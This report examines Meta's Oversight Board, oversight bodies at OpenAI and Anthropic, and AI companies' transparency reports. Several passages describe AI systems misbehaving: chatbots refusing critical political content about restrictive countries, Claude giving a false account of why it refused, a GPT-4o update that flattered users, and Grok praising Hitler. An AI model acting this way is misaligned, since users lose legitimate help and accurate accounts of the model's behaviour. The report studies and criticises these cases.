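The company also rewrote its hate speech policy, renamed it "Hateful Conduct" and removed protections for immigrants and LGBTQ people. According to GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, the new text allowed calls for exclusion and insulting language in political or religious discussions, for example about transgender rights. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* explained that Meta, which had searched for violations itself, would now remove many types of rule-breaking posts only after a user reported them.

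Zuckerberg justified the changes by saying that Meta had been restricting too much speech. The Board's cases give that argument some support, since in many of them Meta had wrongly removed political slogans, news reports or breast cancer awareness posts. Meta announced the changes openly, but there was no outside check on them.

The Board had no part in the decision. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that Zuckerberg had consulted only a "handful" of people at Meta, after a visit to then President-elect Donald Trump. A co-chair of the Board said the changes came as a surprise.

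In February 2025 the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 organisations and advocates, called on all the Board's members to resign. In an open letter, it said the Board had "no real power" and argued that a mass resignation would make Meta's disregard for human rights plain. Members of Congress wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's conduct had left the Board "toothless". The Board's members stayed, and its co-chairs replied that they were investigating the new policies and would issue rulings and recommendations that Meta would have to answer. If the members had resigned, they would have given up the only formal means any outsider had of questioning Meta about the changes.

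The Board responded on 23 April 2025 with 11 decisions containing 17 recommendations. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and for publishing nothing about any study of their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to study those effects, report on its progress every six months, and continually compare Community Notes with fact-checking.

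The Board's rulings on individual posts were mixed. It ordered Meta to remove three posts that called for violence during the British riots of summer 2024 and two anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany. A majority let Meta leave up two videos that mocked transgender people, one of which showed a girl who had won a race, and the two posts with the apartheid-era flag. The Board said the new policies did not affect any of these outcomes, so the rulings neither enforced the old rules nor struck down the new ones.

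Meta committed to little in its answers. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, Meta replied "Assessing Feasibility" on the human rights study. The Board had also objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new policy, saying rules should be neutral, and Meta said it would "consider ways to update the terminology". At the end of 2025, eight months after the ruling, Meta was still assessing whether it could compare Community Notes with fact-checking.

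### The expansion of Community Notes

Before expanding Community Notes outside the United States, Meta did consult the Board, asking in November 2025 which factors should lead it to exclude a country. Meta did not ask whether the system was a good replacement for fact-checking, and the Board did not evaluate how well the system worked in the United States.

The Board answered on 26 March 2026 in *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*. It advised Meta to begin by leaving out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, a history of large disinformation networks, or a continuing crisis or conflict. It also doubted that Community Notes could do much about harmful misinformation, because they appear late and in small numbers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*,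 Meta had told the Board that a note does not result in a strike or reduce a post's reach.

In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to implement the main recommendation "in part". It said it would keep the Board informed and consider the suggested criteria, which "may include a risk matrix". Three months later, it started testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela, Nicaragua, El Salvador and Ecuador.

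The International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checkers, said some of the countries where Meta is testing Community Notes were exactly the kind the Board had warned about. Meta did not address the criticism directly when Engadget asked for comment (*Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). Meta has a partial defence, because users do not see the notes during the test, fact-checking continues, and the Board itself had wanted thorough testing before any launch. But Meta also wrote that it would move on from fact-checking in these countries once Community Notes was working well, despite the Board's advice that the two should exist side by side.

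By September 2026, Meta's American Community Notes programme had 1.4 million contributors, who had written more than 50,000 notes (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). A year earlier, only about 6 percent of the notes written had been published. The publication *Indicator* checked Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked and found Community Notes on 3 percent of them. That is a very small overlap, although AFP earns money from Meta's fact-checking programme elsewhere and volunteers may well choose different posts from professionals.

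### The rules on deepfakes

The Board has had more success getting Meta to label AI-generated material than getting it to rewrite its rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). Meta began adding "AI info" labels widely after the Board recommended them. In 29 days of October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram.

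In mid-2025 the Board called Meta's failure to enforce its AI rules consistently "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* reports that in March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a post without a "High Risk" AI label and urged the company to write separate rules for AI-generated content.

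In a later case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (June 2026), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video impersonating a woman and asked for stronger protection for people who are not public figures. In another, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it ordered the removal of a deepfake of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

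The case decided on 17 September 2026 involved a young woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Someone altered the footage so that she appeared to announce her appointment to an official health post and to give dietary advice while eating junk food. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company left the video up because its bullying policy bans "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but does not cover fabrications of what a person said or did.

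The Board overturned that decision too. It called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Meta promised to comply with the ruling within seven days and to respond to the recommendations after a review.

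Meta said it had applied its rule correctly, so better enforcement would not have helped the woman. The rule was too narrow. The Board could get this video and identical copies taken down, but the next person in her position will need another appeal or a new rule, which only Meta can write.

### The dispute over money

Meta's funding of the Board became uncertain in 2026. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board than before.

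On 28 May 2026 the Board announced that it had secured new funding. Paolo Carozza, one of its co-chairs, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the money would cover operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring cases and responding to recommendations. Reuters reported the sum as $13 million, less than half of what Meta had earlier pledged for a single year.

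Tolomia reported that the Board had received only half of its 2028 funding by then because the two sides were still discussing its future, including whether it might work for other companies such as AI developers. A Board spokesperson said that nobody had made a decision and that the Board's daily work had not changed.

Meta can't reclaim the money it has paid into the irrevocable trust, as the trust's designers intended, but it isn't obliged to pay in any more. There is no public evidence that Meta is punishing the Board for its rulings. Platformer's sources point instead to the cost of building AI infrastructure and a general move from human to automated moderation. Still, the Board's members have to judge a company that will soon decide whether the Board survives.

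### The arguments for and against the Board

The critics' best argument is that Meta obeys the Board when doing so requires little of the company, as with restoring a post. Ending fact-checking and loosening the hate speech policy affected far more speech than all of the Board's rulings together, and Meta did both without asking the Board. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of long-standing opponents, concluded from this that "clearly the experiment has failed".

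Some critics also doubt the Board's independence. *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (Juha Tuovinen, Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the Board, like Meta, has begun to tolerate more harmful speech. In 2021 the Board upheld the removal of a video of people in blackface, reasoning that stereotypes can build up to create an atmosphere that encourages discrimination. In April 2025 a majority of the Board required a much closer link between a post and a specific harm, and let the apartheid-era flags and the videos of transgender people stay up.

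If Tuovinen is right, the standard for measuring drift is also drifting. But he is cautious about the evidence because the cases differ in kind, the 2025 decisions were split, and the Board's membership has changed. A simpler explanation is that the Board weighs each case afresh and isn't very consistent. It also ruled against Meta in five of the nine full decisions it published that day.

Defenders of the Board would judge it against what Meta would have been like without it. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Board's four co-chairs, including Aswad and Carozza, say its recommendations led to Meta's protocol for handling crises, clearer notices to users and a fairer system of strikes. They are describing their own work, but Meta's reports confirm many of the changes, and users of other platforms have no comparable body to appeal to.

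The Board can also obtain facts that outsiders can't. Meta told the Board how many removals the word "shaheed" was causing. In a 2025 case, the Board found that Meta's internal criteria for identifying hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation, and Meta promised to publish a fuller one. This was an enforcement gap in the strict sense, and users could not have found it by reading the public rules.

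I don't think either argument defeats the other.

### The five steps applied to the Board

The Board can take a case about a single post through most of the chain. A user detects the problem, the Board publishes the case and rules on it, and Meta must follow the ruling. Anyone can then check whether the post is up.

The Board has a harder time detecting drift in a whole policy, because it mostly learns of problems through appeals. A whistleblower revealed that Meta was using cross-check to treat prominent users differently, and Reuters found the internal rules that let Meta's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. The Board is much better at getting information disclosed. Once it knew about cross-check, it got Meta to admit to "a lack of governance" and published a detailed account of the programme.

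The Board can also judge Meta's policies against a standard outside the company's rulebook, but it cannot compel Meta to change them. In April 2025, it asked Meta for a human rights study. Meta's reply followed the system's rules but did not commit the company to doing the study.

The Board can verify what Meta has done when Meta supplies the data or the Board can collect its own, as with the Iranian slogan. The Board's work on elections has been less successful. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, it asked Meta to create a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to publish the results. In June 2025, Meta reported that it had implemented the recommendation with a framework of eight "pillars". The Board welcomed this but noted that it had not yet seen the framework in use.

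In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest movement. It also restricted the advertising accounts of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

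In a statement on 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026) called these "recurring enforcement failures". Meta often publishes counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but it still had no public measure of how well its election enforcement worked. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether the errors over No Kings and Lula were isolated or part of a pattern.

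## Do AI companies' own boards and councils have power over content rules?

Meta is the only leading AI developer with a body like the Oversight Board, which issues binding rulings on users' appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies that are somewhat independent of management. One can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and another appoints most of Anthropic's directors, but neither company designed these powers with content rules in mind. The body that deals most directly with how ChatGPT talks to people can only give advice.

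### Three bodies at two companies

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its directors on "critical safety and security decisions". According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the first members included chief executive Sam Altman, the chief scientist and the head of security, so several of them would have been reviewing their own work. That September, Altman left and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, became chair. OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

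The committee became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI settled the terms of its new corporate structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It can now halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. He is not on the company's own board, but he may attend its meetings and see its safety information. He told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee's concerns included chatbots' effects on mental health as well as catastrophic dangers. He would not say whether it had ever stopped a release.

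The committee's power to delay releases could catch some kinds of drift, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The committee already had that power at the time, but there is no public sign that it reviewed the update, which OpenAI regarded as subtle. The power would not cover a rewrite of the usage policy or the Model Spec, because OpenAI can change either text without releasing a model.

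The second body works much more closely on content. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a group that will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Its subjects include how ChatGPT should behave in "complex or sensitive situations". Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight original members, mostly psychologists, psychiatrists and researchers on children's use of technology. OpenAI's own list later had only six names, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and no explanation accompanied it. The company promised the council regular meetings but did not promise it a vote, and wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

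Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors to the company's board, and Yoshino and Lemos report that the trust's appointees now hold a majority. In principle this gives the trust more power than any other body described here, since directors can replace the chief executive. But the trustees would have to use that power indirectly. If Anthropic quietly loosened Claude's rules on self-harm, the trust could choose directors who objected, and those directors could then press management to change course.

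Outsiders cannot easily know how the trust would act. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but complain that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it. They also cite Suzanne Nossel, a fellow member of the Oversight Board, who criticises Claude's constitution for lacking an enforcement mechanism and any recognition of users' rights.

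There is less evidence of outside oversight at other developers. In 2023, Schuett and two co-authors described an Institutional Review Committee that oversaw the human rights policy of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but like Microsoft's advisory committee, it was part of the company. There is no public sign of a comparable outside body at xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta's Oversight Board covers posts on the company's platforms, including AI-generated ones, but Meta wrote its chatbot standards without the Board.

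### Independence, force and access

Schuett and co-authors describe the choices a company faces when designing an ethics board, including who sits on it, whether its decisions are binding and what resources it has. Existing bodies differ widely on three points that matter for content rules.

| Body | Independence | Binding force | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors; the chair is not on the company's own board | Can halt a model's release | The chair may attend company board meetings and see safety information |
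| OpenAI's Expert Council | Outside experts whom OpenAI selects | None | Meetings and briefings that OpenAI arranges |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees outside management, on one-year terms | Appoints most directors; shareholders can override some decisions | Unclear, since the agreement is not public |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Members whom Meta cannot fire, with funding from Meta | Binding on posts, advisory on rules | Briefings from Meta and answers about cases |

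OpenAI has a council of experts on chatbots and mental health, which has no authority, and a risk committee that has authority but a much wider job. Schuett and co-authors point out that directors often work part-time and depend on management for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. An ethics board could be that ally if it could communicate directly with the directors, ideally with a risk committee. OpenAI's announcement of its council mentions contact only with the company's own teams. Setting up a formal channel between the council and the risk committee would take very little effort.

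Schuett and co-authors also suggest that an ethics board could interpret a company's principles, in general or in a particular case. They expect this to work best when the principles are public and the board's interpretation is binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long statements of principle, but neither has given an outside body final authority to interpret them. OpenAI can therefore decide for itself whether a new rule, such as one on sexual content, is consistent with the Model Spec.

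An extra board can also do harm. If a company's own teams rely on it to catch problems, they may check less carefully themselves, which is dangerous if the board has time only for a quick look. A company may also use principles mainly for public relations, which is known as "ethics washing". These risks don't rule out a board, but they are good reasons to look at what a company does when its advisers disagree with it.

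### OpenAI's plan for erotica

On 14 October 2025, the same day OpenAI introduced its Expert Council, Altman promised erotica for verified adults. He presented this as treating adult users like adults, which is reasonable, since written erotica is legal for adults in many countries and a blanket refusal restricts people who have done nothing wrong. But he announced it without telling his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had held its first formal meeting only the week before.

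OpenAI briefed the council on its "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited by The Decoder. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the material. One member referred to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach".

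OpenAI's own figures gave the second objection some support. The company planned to estimate users' ages automatically, but at one point its system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. Applied to all of them, a system with that error rate would have classed about 12 million as adults. Many of those would never have looked for erotica, and OpenAI might have improved the system before launch. But with that error rate, the company could hardly promise that only adults would have access.

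OpenAI continued with the project after the meeting. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a plan limited to text, though it is unclear whether the council influenced that limit. The company delayed the launch twice. On 25 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to objections from staff, investors and advisers, while Android Authority mentions only staff and investors. The investors thought the plan was too risky for a small commercial gain. OpenAI was also pulling back elsewhere that week, when it closed its Sora video app and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

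The council may well have had some influence. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and emotional dependence was the council's first objection. But the company kept working on the feature for about two months after the council's unanimous warning, and gave it up only once employees and investors were also unhappy. If the investors had expected large profits, the council's advice might have mattered much less.

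The public learned of the council's position from a newspaper. OpenAI had no duty to publish the advice or answer it, whereas Meta must answer its Board's recommendations in public. OpenAI also does not need the council's agreement to revive the plan. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

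Advice seems to have worked better on smaller questions. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked several of its future members about parental controls. OpenAI says they helped decide which controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI had already decided to introduce the controls and wanted help doing it well.

### Earlier failures at Google and Axon

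In March 2019, Google announced an external council on advanced technology, but closed it about a week later, before it could advise on a product. The closure came after Google employees and others protested against some of the people chosen for the council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced, without first consulting the board, that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. Schuett and co-authors recount that nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, and later that year it announced a new council to give feedback on a limited number of its products.

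Even members of a purely advisory body can resign in protest, which can embarrass a company into changing its decision. But the members who leave lose whatever access they had, and the company chooses their successors.

### The Oversight Board looks for work in AI

Members of Meta's Oversight Board think they can offer AI companies something stronger than an advisory council. In *What We’re Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) announced that the Board would press for safeguards in the design of language models and engage with more companies. A month earlier, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, he had described its talks with AI developers as "really preliminary". A source told Engadget that some of those developers had privately said they were open to working with the Board.

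The Board cannot take such work without Meta's consent. Its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) define its purpose as ruling on important pieces of content and advising on "Meta's content policies", and Meta would have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents. The Board raised the matter in autumn 2025, but Engadget reported in April 2026 that Meta had not moved forward.

Meta has agreed to change the documents before, for instance to let the Board's trust fund a new organisation that settles content disputes in Europe. It has more reason to hesitate this time because its staff have briefed Board members on the inner workings of its moderation systems, and those members would now be advising Meta's competitors in AI. Meta's caution is understandable, but by refusing to change the documents, the company can prevent its own reviewer from finding other clients. Income from those clients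 would make the Board less dependent on Meta.

Whether the Board's method would suit chatbots is less certain. The Board can take months over a case and hears only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. When it rules that a post should go back up, people can read the post again. A chatbot's answer is usually private, and the user may get a different one by asking again, so a ruling on a single answer would change little. An AI company's board would probably have to rule on the policy itself, on which Meta's Board can only advise, or on the results of a large set of test prompts.

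The campaign has continued regardless. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience at Meta to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Two weeks later, the Oversight Board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

### The Board's test of ten models

Anyone can test a commercial model without its developer's permission. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It picked five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

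The Board chose four targets for each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and gave every model seven requests about each target. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether the leader had done a good job. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a satirical poem about such violence. The Board repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 usable answers. It sorted them into refusals and non-refusals with automated classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample.

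The models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. There was no such gap for the other requests. The models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time in both groups and refused more than nine in ten requests involving violence.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of the requests for critical material about restrictive places and 16 percent of those about permissive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the first group and none of the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused the two groups at nearly the same rate, 24 and 23 percent, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The gap does not seem to be an unavoidable feature of the technology, since some developers' models showed none.

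Some refusals were also misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president and wrote, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it made the flyer all five times when asked for one targeting Donald Trump, and all five for King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so the reply doesn't show what rule, if any, Anthropic had set. But a user who received it would have believed that the model treated all political figures alike, when it did not.

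Carozza called the pattern "censorship by proxy" in an interview with Engadget. In the study's example, demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China get less help from a chatbot, although Australian law allows the protest. The Board sent its requests from Australia to make this point.

The wording of the flyer request weakens the example. The request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so it could reasonably be read as asking for a flyer to hand out in Bangkok or Riyadh, where doing so could lead to prison. Several refusals mentioned that danger. Refusing for that reason may still be paternalistic, but it is different from obeying a foreign censor. The limerick request did not mention a protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer.

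The results for Taiwan are also hard to reconcile with the Board's explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Taiwan's speech laws cannot explain that difference. The model may have learned to treat the whole subject as sensitive, perhaps because of the dispute with China. The Board acknowledges that it cannot identify the cause, which could be the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

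The test was also limited to English and ten places. The Board reached the models through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so the results may not match what people see in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. It tested each model once, so it could not measure drift, and AI companies have since released newer models. The gap between the two groups is too large to plausibly be an accident of sampling, but its exact size is uncertain.

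The Board asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human rights law, and tell users when a law or company rule has led to a refusal. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reported that the Associated Press had emailed several AI companies about the study and received no immediate reply. No developer, including Meta, has to respond to the Board's research, and Meta had no part in it.

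## What do transparency reports reveal, and what can they leave out?

AI companies publish some information about their content rules without a board asking for it. Most of it is counts, such as the number of accounts banned or reports of child abuse material sent to the authorities. These counts show that a company enforces its rules to some extent, but they rarely show whether enforcement has drifted by becoming stricter or more lenient.

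### What the companies publish

Anthropic gives the most detail on bans. It opened its Transparency Hub in February 2025 with figures on banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, child safety reports and government requests for data, and has updated them every six months since.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
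| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The hub does not give the number of Claude's users or an estimate of how many people break the rules, so readers can't turn these counts into rates.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has no totals for bans or appeals. For the first half of 2026, it lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and 794 government requests for user data. OpenAI publishes separate figures on content moderation in Europe because the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires them. Anthropic also publishes these figures, but only for the features of Claude's app that the law covers.

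Google publishes totals for its child safety reports but does not show how many involve AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a summary of an Ars Technica article. Meta regularly publishes enforcement figures for posts on Facebook and Instagram, but nothing comparable for its chatbots. xAI appears to publish no regular enforcement figures for Grok.

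OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also describe cases in which they caught spies, fraudsters or hackers using their models. These reports are often more informative than the totals, but the companies choose the cases, and numbers taken from them can mislead. For example, *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) bases its headline figure on 560 of 832 accounts that Anthropic had analysed, while the company was banning millions of accounts.

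System cards report a different figure, the share of test prompts that a new model handles correctly. Anthropic's cards usually include both how often the model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Both are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

Companies change these tests as models improve. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced harder test conversations because its newer models were scoring close to the maximum on the old prompts. That is sensible, but readers can't compare scores over time unless the company also runs an older model on the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

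Changelogs are the most direct evidence of drift in written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently given users about a month's notice of a new usage policy. But someone still has to read the changes. OpenAI's first rewrite of its self-harm rule was public for 17 months before the Raines' lawyers raised it.

xAI has published some of Grok's standing instructions since May 2025, when an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The instructions are on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can compare versions. In July 2025, readers could see that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and that it deleted the line after Grok praised Hitler. The company later blamed other instructions in outdated code. Readers of the public version may therefore have been looking at the wrong text.

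### One total with three explanations

Suppose a company bans its chatbot from writing abuse about real people. In one period, users make 100,000 requests that break the rule. The company detects half of them and reports 50,000 enforcement actions. In the next period, it reports 30,000.

The drop could be good news if users made only 60,000 such requests and the company still caught half. But the company might have narrowed the rule to allow insults aimed at politicians, which excluded 40,000 requests that used to count, and caught half of the remaining 60,000. Or a new filter might have caught only 30 percent of 100,000 violations, with no change in the rule or in what users requested.

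| What happened | Requests that break the old rule | Requests that break the current rule | Share detected | Actions reported | Old-rule violations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fewer violations | 60,000 | 60,000 | 50% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Narrower rule | 100,000 | 60,000 | 50% | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Weaker detection | 100,000 | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 | 70,000 |

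The company would publish the same total in all three cases. But if violations fell, 30,000 abusive requests went unpunished, while in the other two cases 70,000 did. Some of the 70,000 may be harmless jokes about politicians that the company was right to allow, but readers can't consider that unless they know about the change.

To tell the explanations apart, the company would need to check a random sample of conversations, including those its filter had passed. Suppose there are 10 million conversations in each period, each conversation contains at most one violation, and reviewers read 10,000 conversations per period. They should find about 100 violations in the first period.

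In the second period, the reviewers apply both the old rule and the current one. If violations have fallen, they find about 60 under either rule. If the company has narrowed the rule, they find about 100 under the old version and 60 under the new one. If detection has weakened, they find about 100 under both, of which the filter caught only 30.

So besides its total, the company would have to publish an estimate of all violations under a fixed definition, the share it detected, and a dated record of rule changes with counts under the old and new wording. The sample must also be big enough, because a true figure of 100 could easily come out as 85 or 115 by chance. Rarer violations would require sampling far more than 10,000 conversations.

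A real filter also acts against some users who broke no rules. The example leaves out their number because it assumes that every enforcement action was correct. The company could estimate that number by having different reviewers re-examine a random sample of its actions, whether or not the users appealed.

Large companies can do all of this. Meta has for years used samples of views to publish estimates of how often people see certain kinds of banned content on Facebook. Sampling private chats is more intrusive, but AI companies already analyse them in bulk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure measured how common a problem was rather than how often the company responded to it.

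### Applying the example to real figures

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Claude may have gained many users, more of them may have broken the rules, or Anthropic may have become better at catching those who did. Anthropic says it regularly updates both its Usage Policy and its classifiers, the automated filters that look for violations, so changes in the rules or in detection could always be part of the explanation.

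Anthropic's stated grounds for bans have also grown. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on which countries may use Claude. Bans for using Claude from an unsupported country are presumably counted in the same total as bans for harmful content. The wider wording predates the big jump, so it can't fully explain it.

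The appeals figures in Anthropic's latest transparency report (2026) deserve more attention than the ban figures. About one appeal in nine succeeded, compared with one in 30 in the previous half-year. Anthropic could be making more mistakes, or it could have become more willing to admit them. If all bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. People outside Anthropic can only guess at the real number, but it is probably much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead.

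Anthropic changed the unit in its child safety figures. It counted 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. One report can cover several pieces of content, so the last figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Anthropic also changed its detection methods, at first looking only for copies of known images and later adding classifiers that can find new ones.

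Anthropic published a useful breakdown of the 15,079 reports by detection method. Matches with known images produced 12,614 of them, and the classifier for new material produced 2,018, or about 13%. The published categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the other 254.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later and 126,597 a year after that. This increase doesn't show that abuse on ChatGPT became 130 times as common because, as OpenAI explains, several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, and the total includes follow-up reports. OpenAI reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, while Anthropic describes material that users upload, so it is unwise to rank the two companies by their totals.

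### How the companies compare

| Company | Denominators | Error rates | Stable definitions | Notice of rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No number of users or violations | Appeals and overturned bans, but no check of unappealed bans | Grounds for bans widened; child safety unit changed | Archive of old policies; recent notice of about a month |
| OpenAI | None for enforcement; a separate estimate for mental health | No appeals on its main page; test scores in system cards | Explains how it counts child safety reports | Public changelogs; recent notice of about a month |
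| Google | AI not separated from other services in child safety totals | None specific to Gemini's users | Hard to judge without separate AI figures | Public guidelines for Gemini, but not the detailed instructions |
| Meta | Estimates for some banned posts; none for chatbots | Appeals and restored posts; none for chatbots | Published categories for posts | Changelog for posts; chatbot standards kept internal |
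| xAI | None | No regular figures for users | No regular series to compare | Some of Grok's instructions, with their revision history |

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT tried to measure openness more systematically in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They gave each of 13 companies one point for every item it disclosed from a list of 100, such as the source of its training data or its process for enforcing usage policies. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could contest the results. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM received 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

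Five of the items concern the usage policy: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the policy, statistics on enforcement, and differences between regions. Anthropic scored on all five, Google on four, OpenAI and xAI on three, and Meta on two. Every company scored on permitted users and uses, so Meta got nothing for its enforcement process, its statistics or regional differences.

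Seven more items cover monitoring after release, including whether a company reports misuse and protects outside researchers from legal action. OpenAI scored highest of the five companies on these items with five points, followed by Anthropic with four, Google with three, Meta with two and xAI with zero.

Companies earn points on these scores for publishing a figure, even if the figure is wrong or the policy is bad. For example, xAI did as well as OpenAI on the usage policy items a few months before Grok's image scandal. The scores also apply to models from early 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, and some disclosures have changed since. In August 2025, xAI published refusal rates in a model card for Grok 4.

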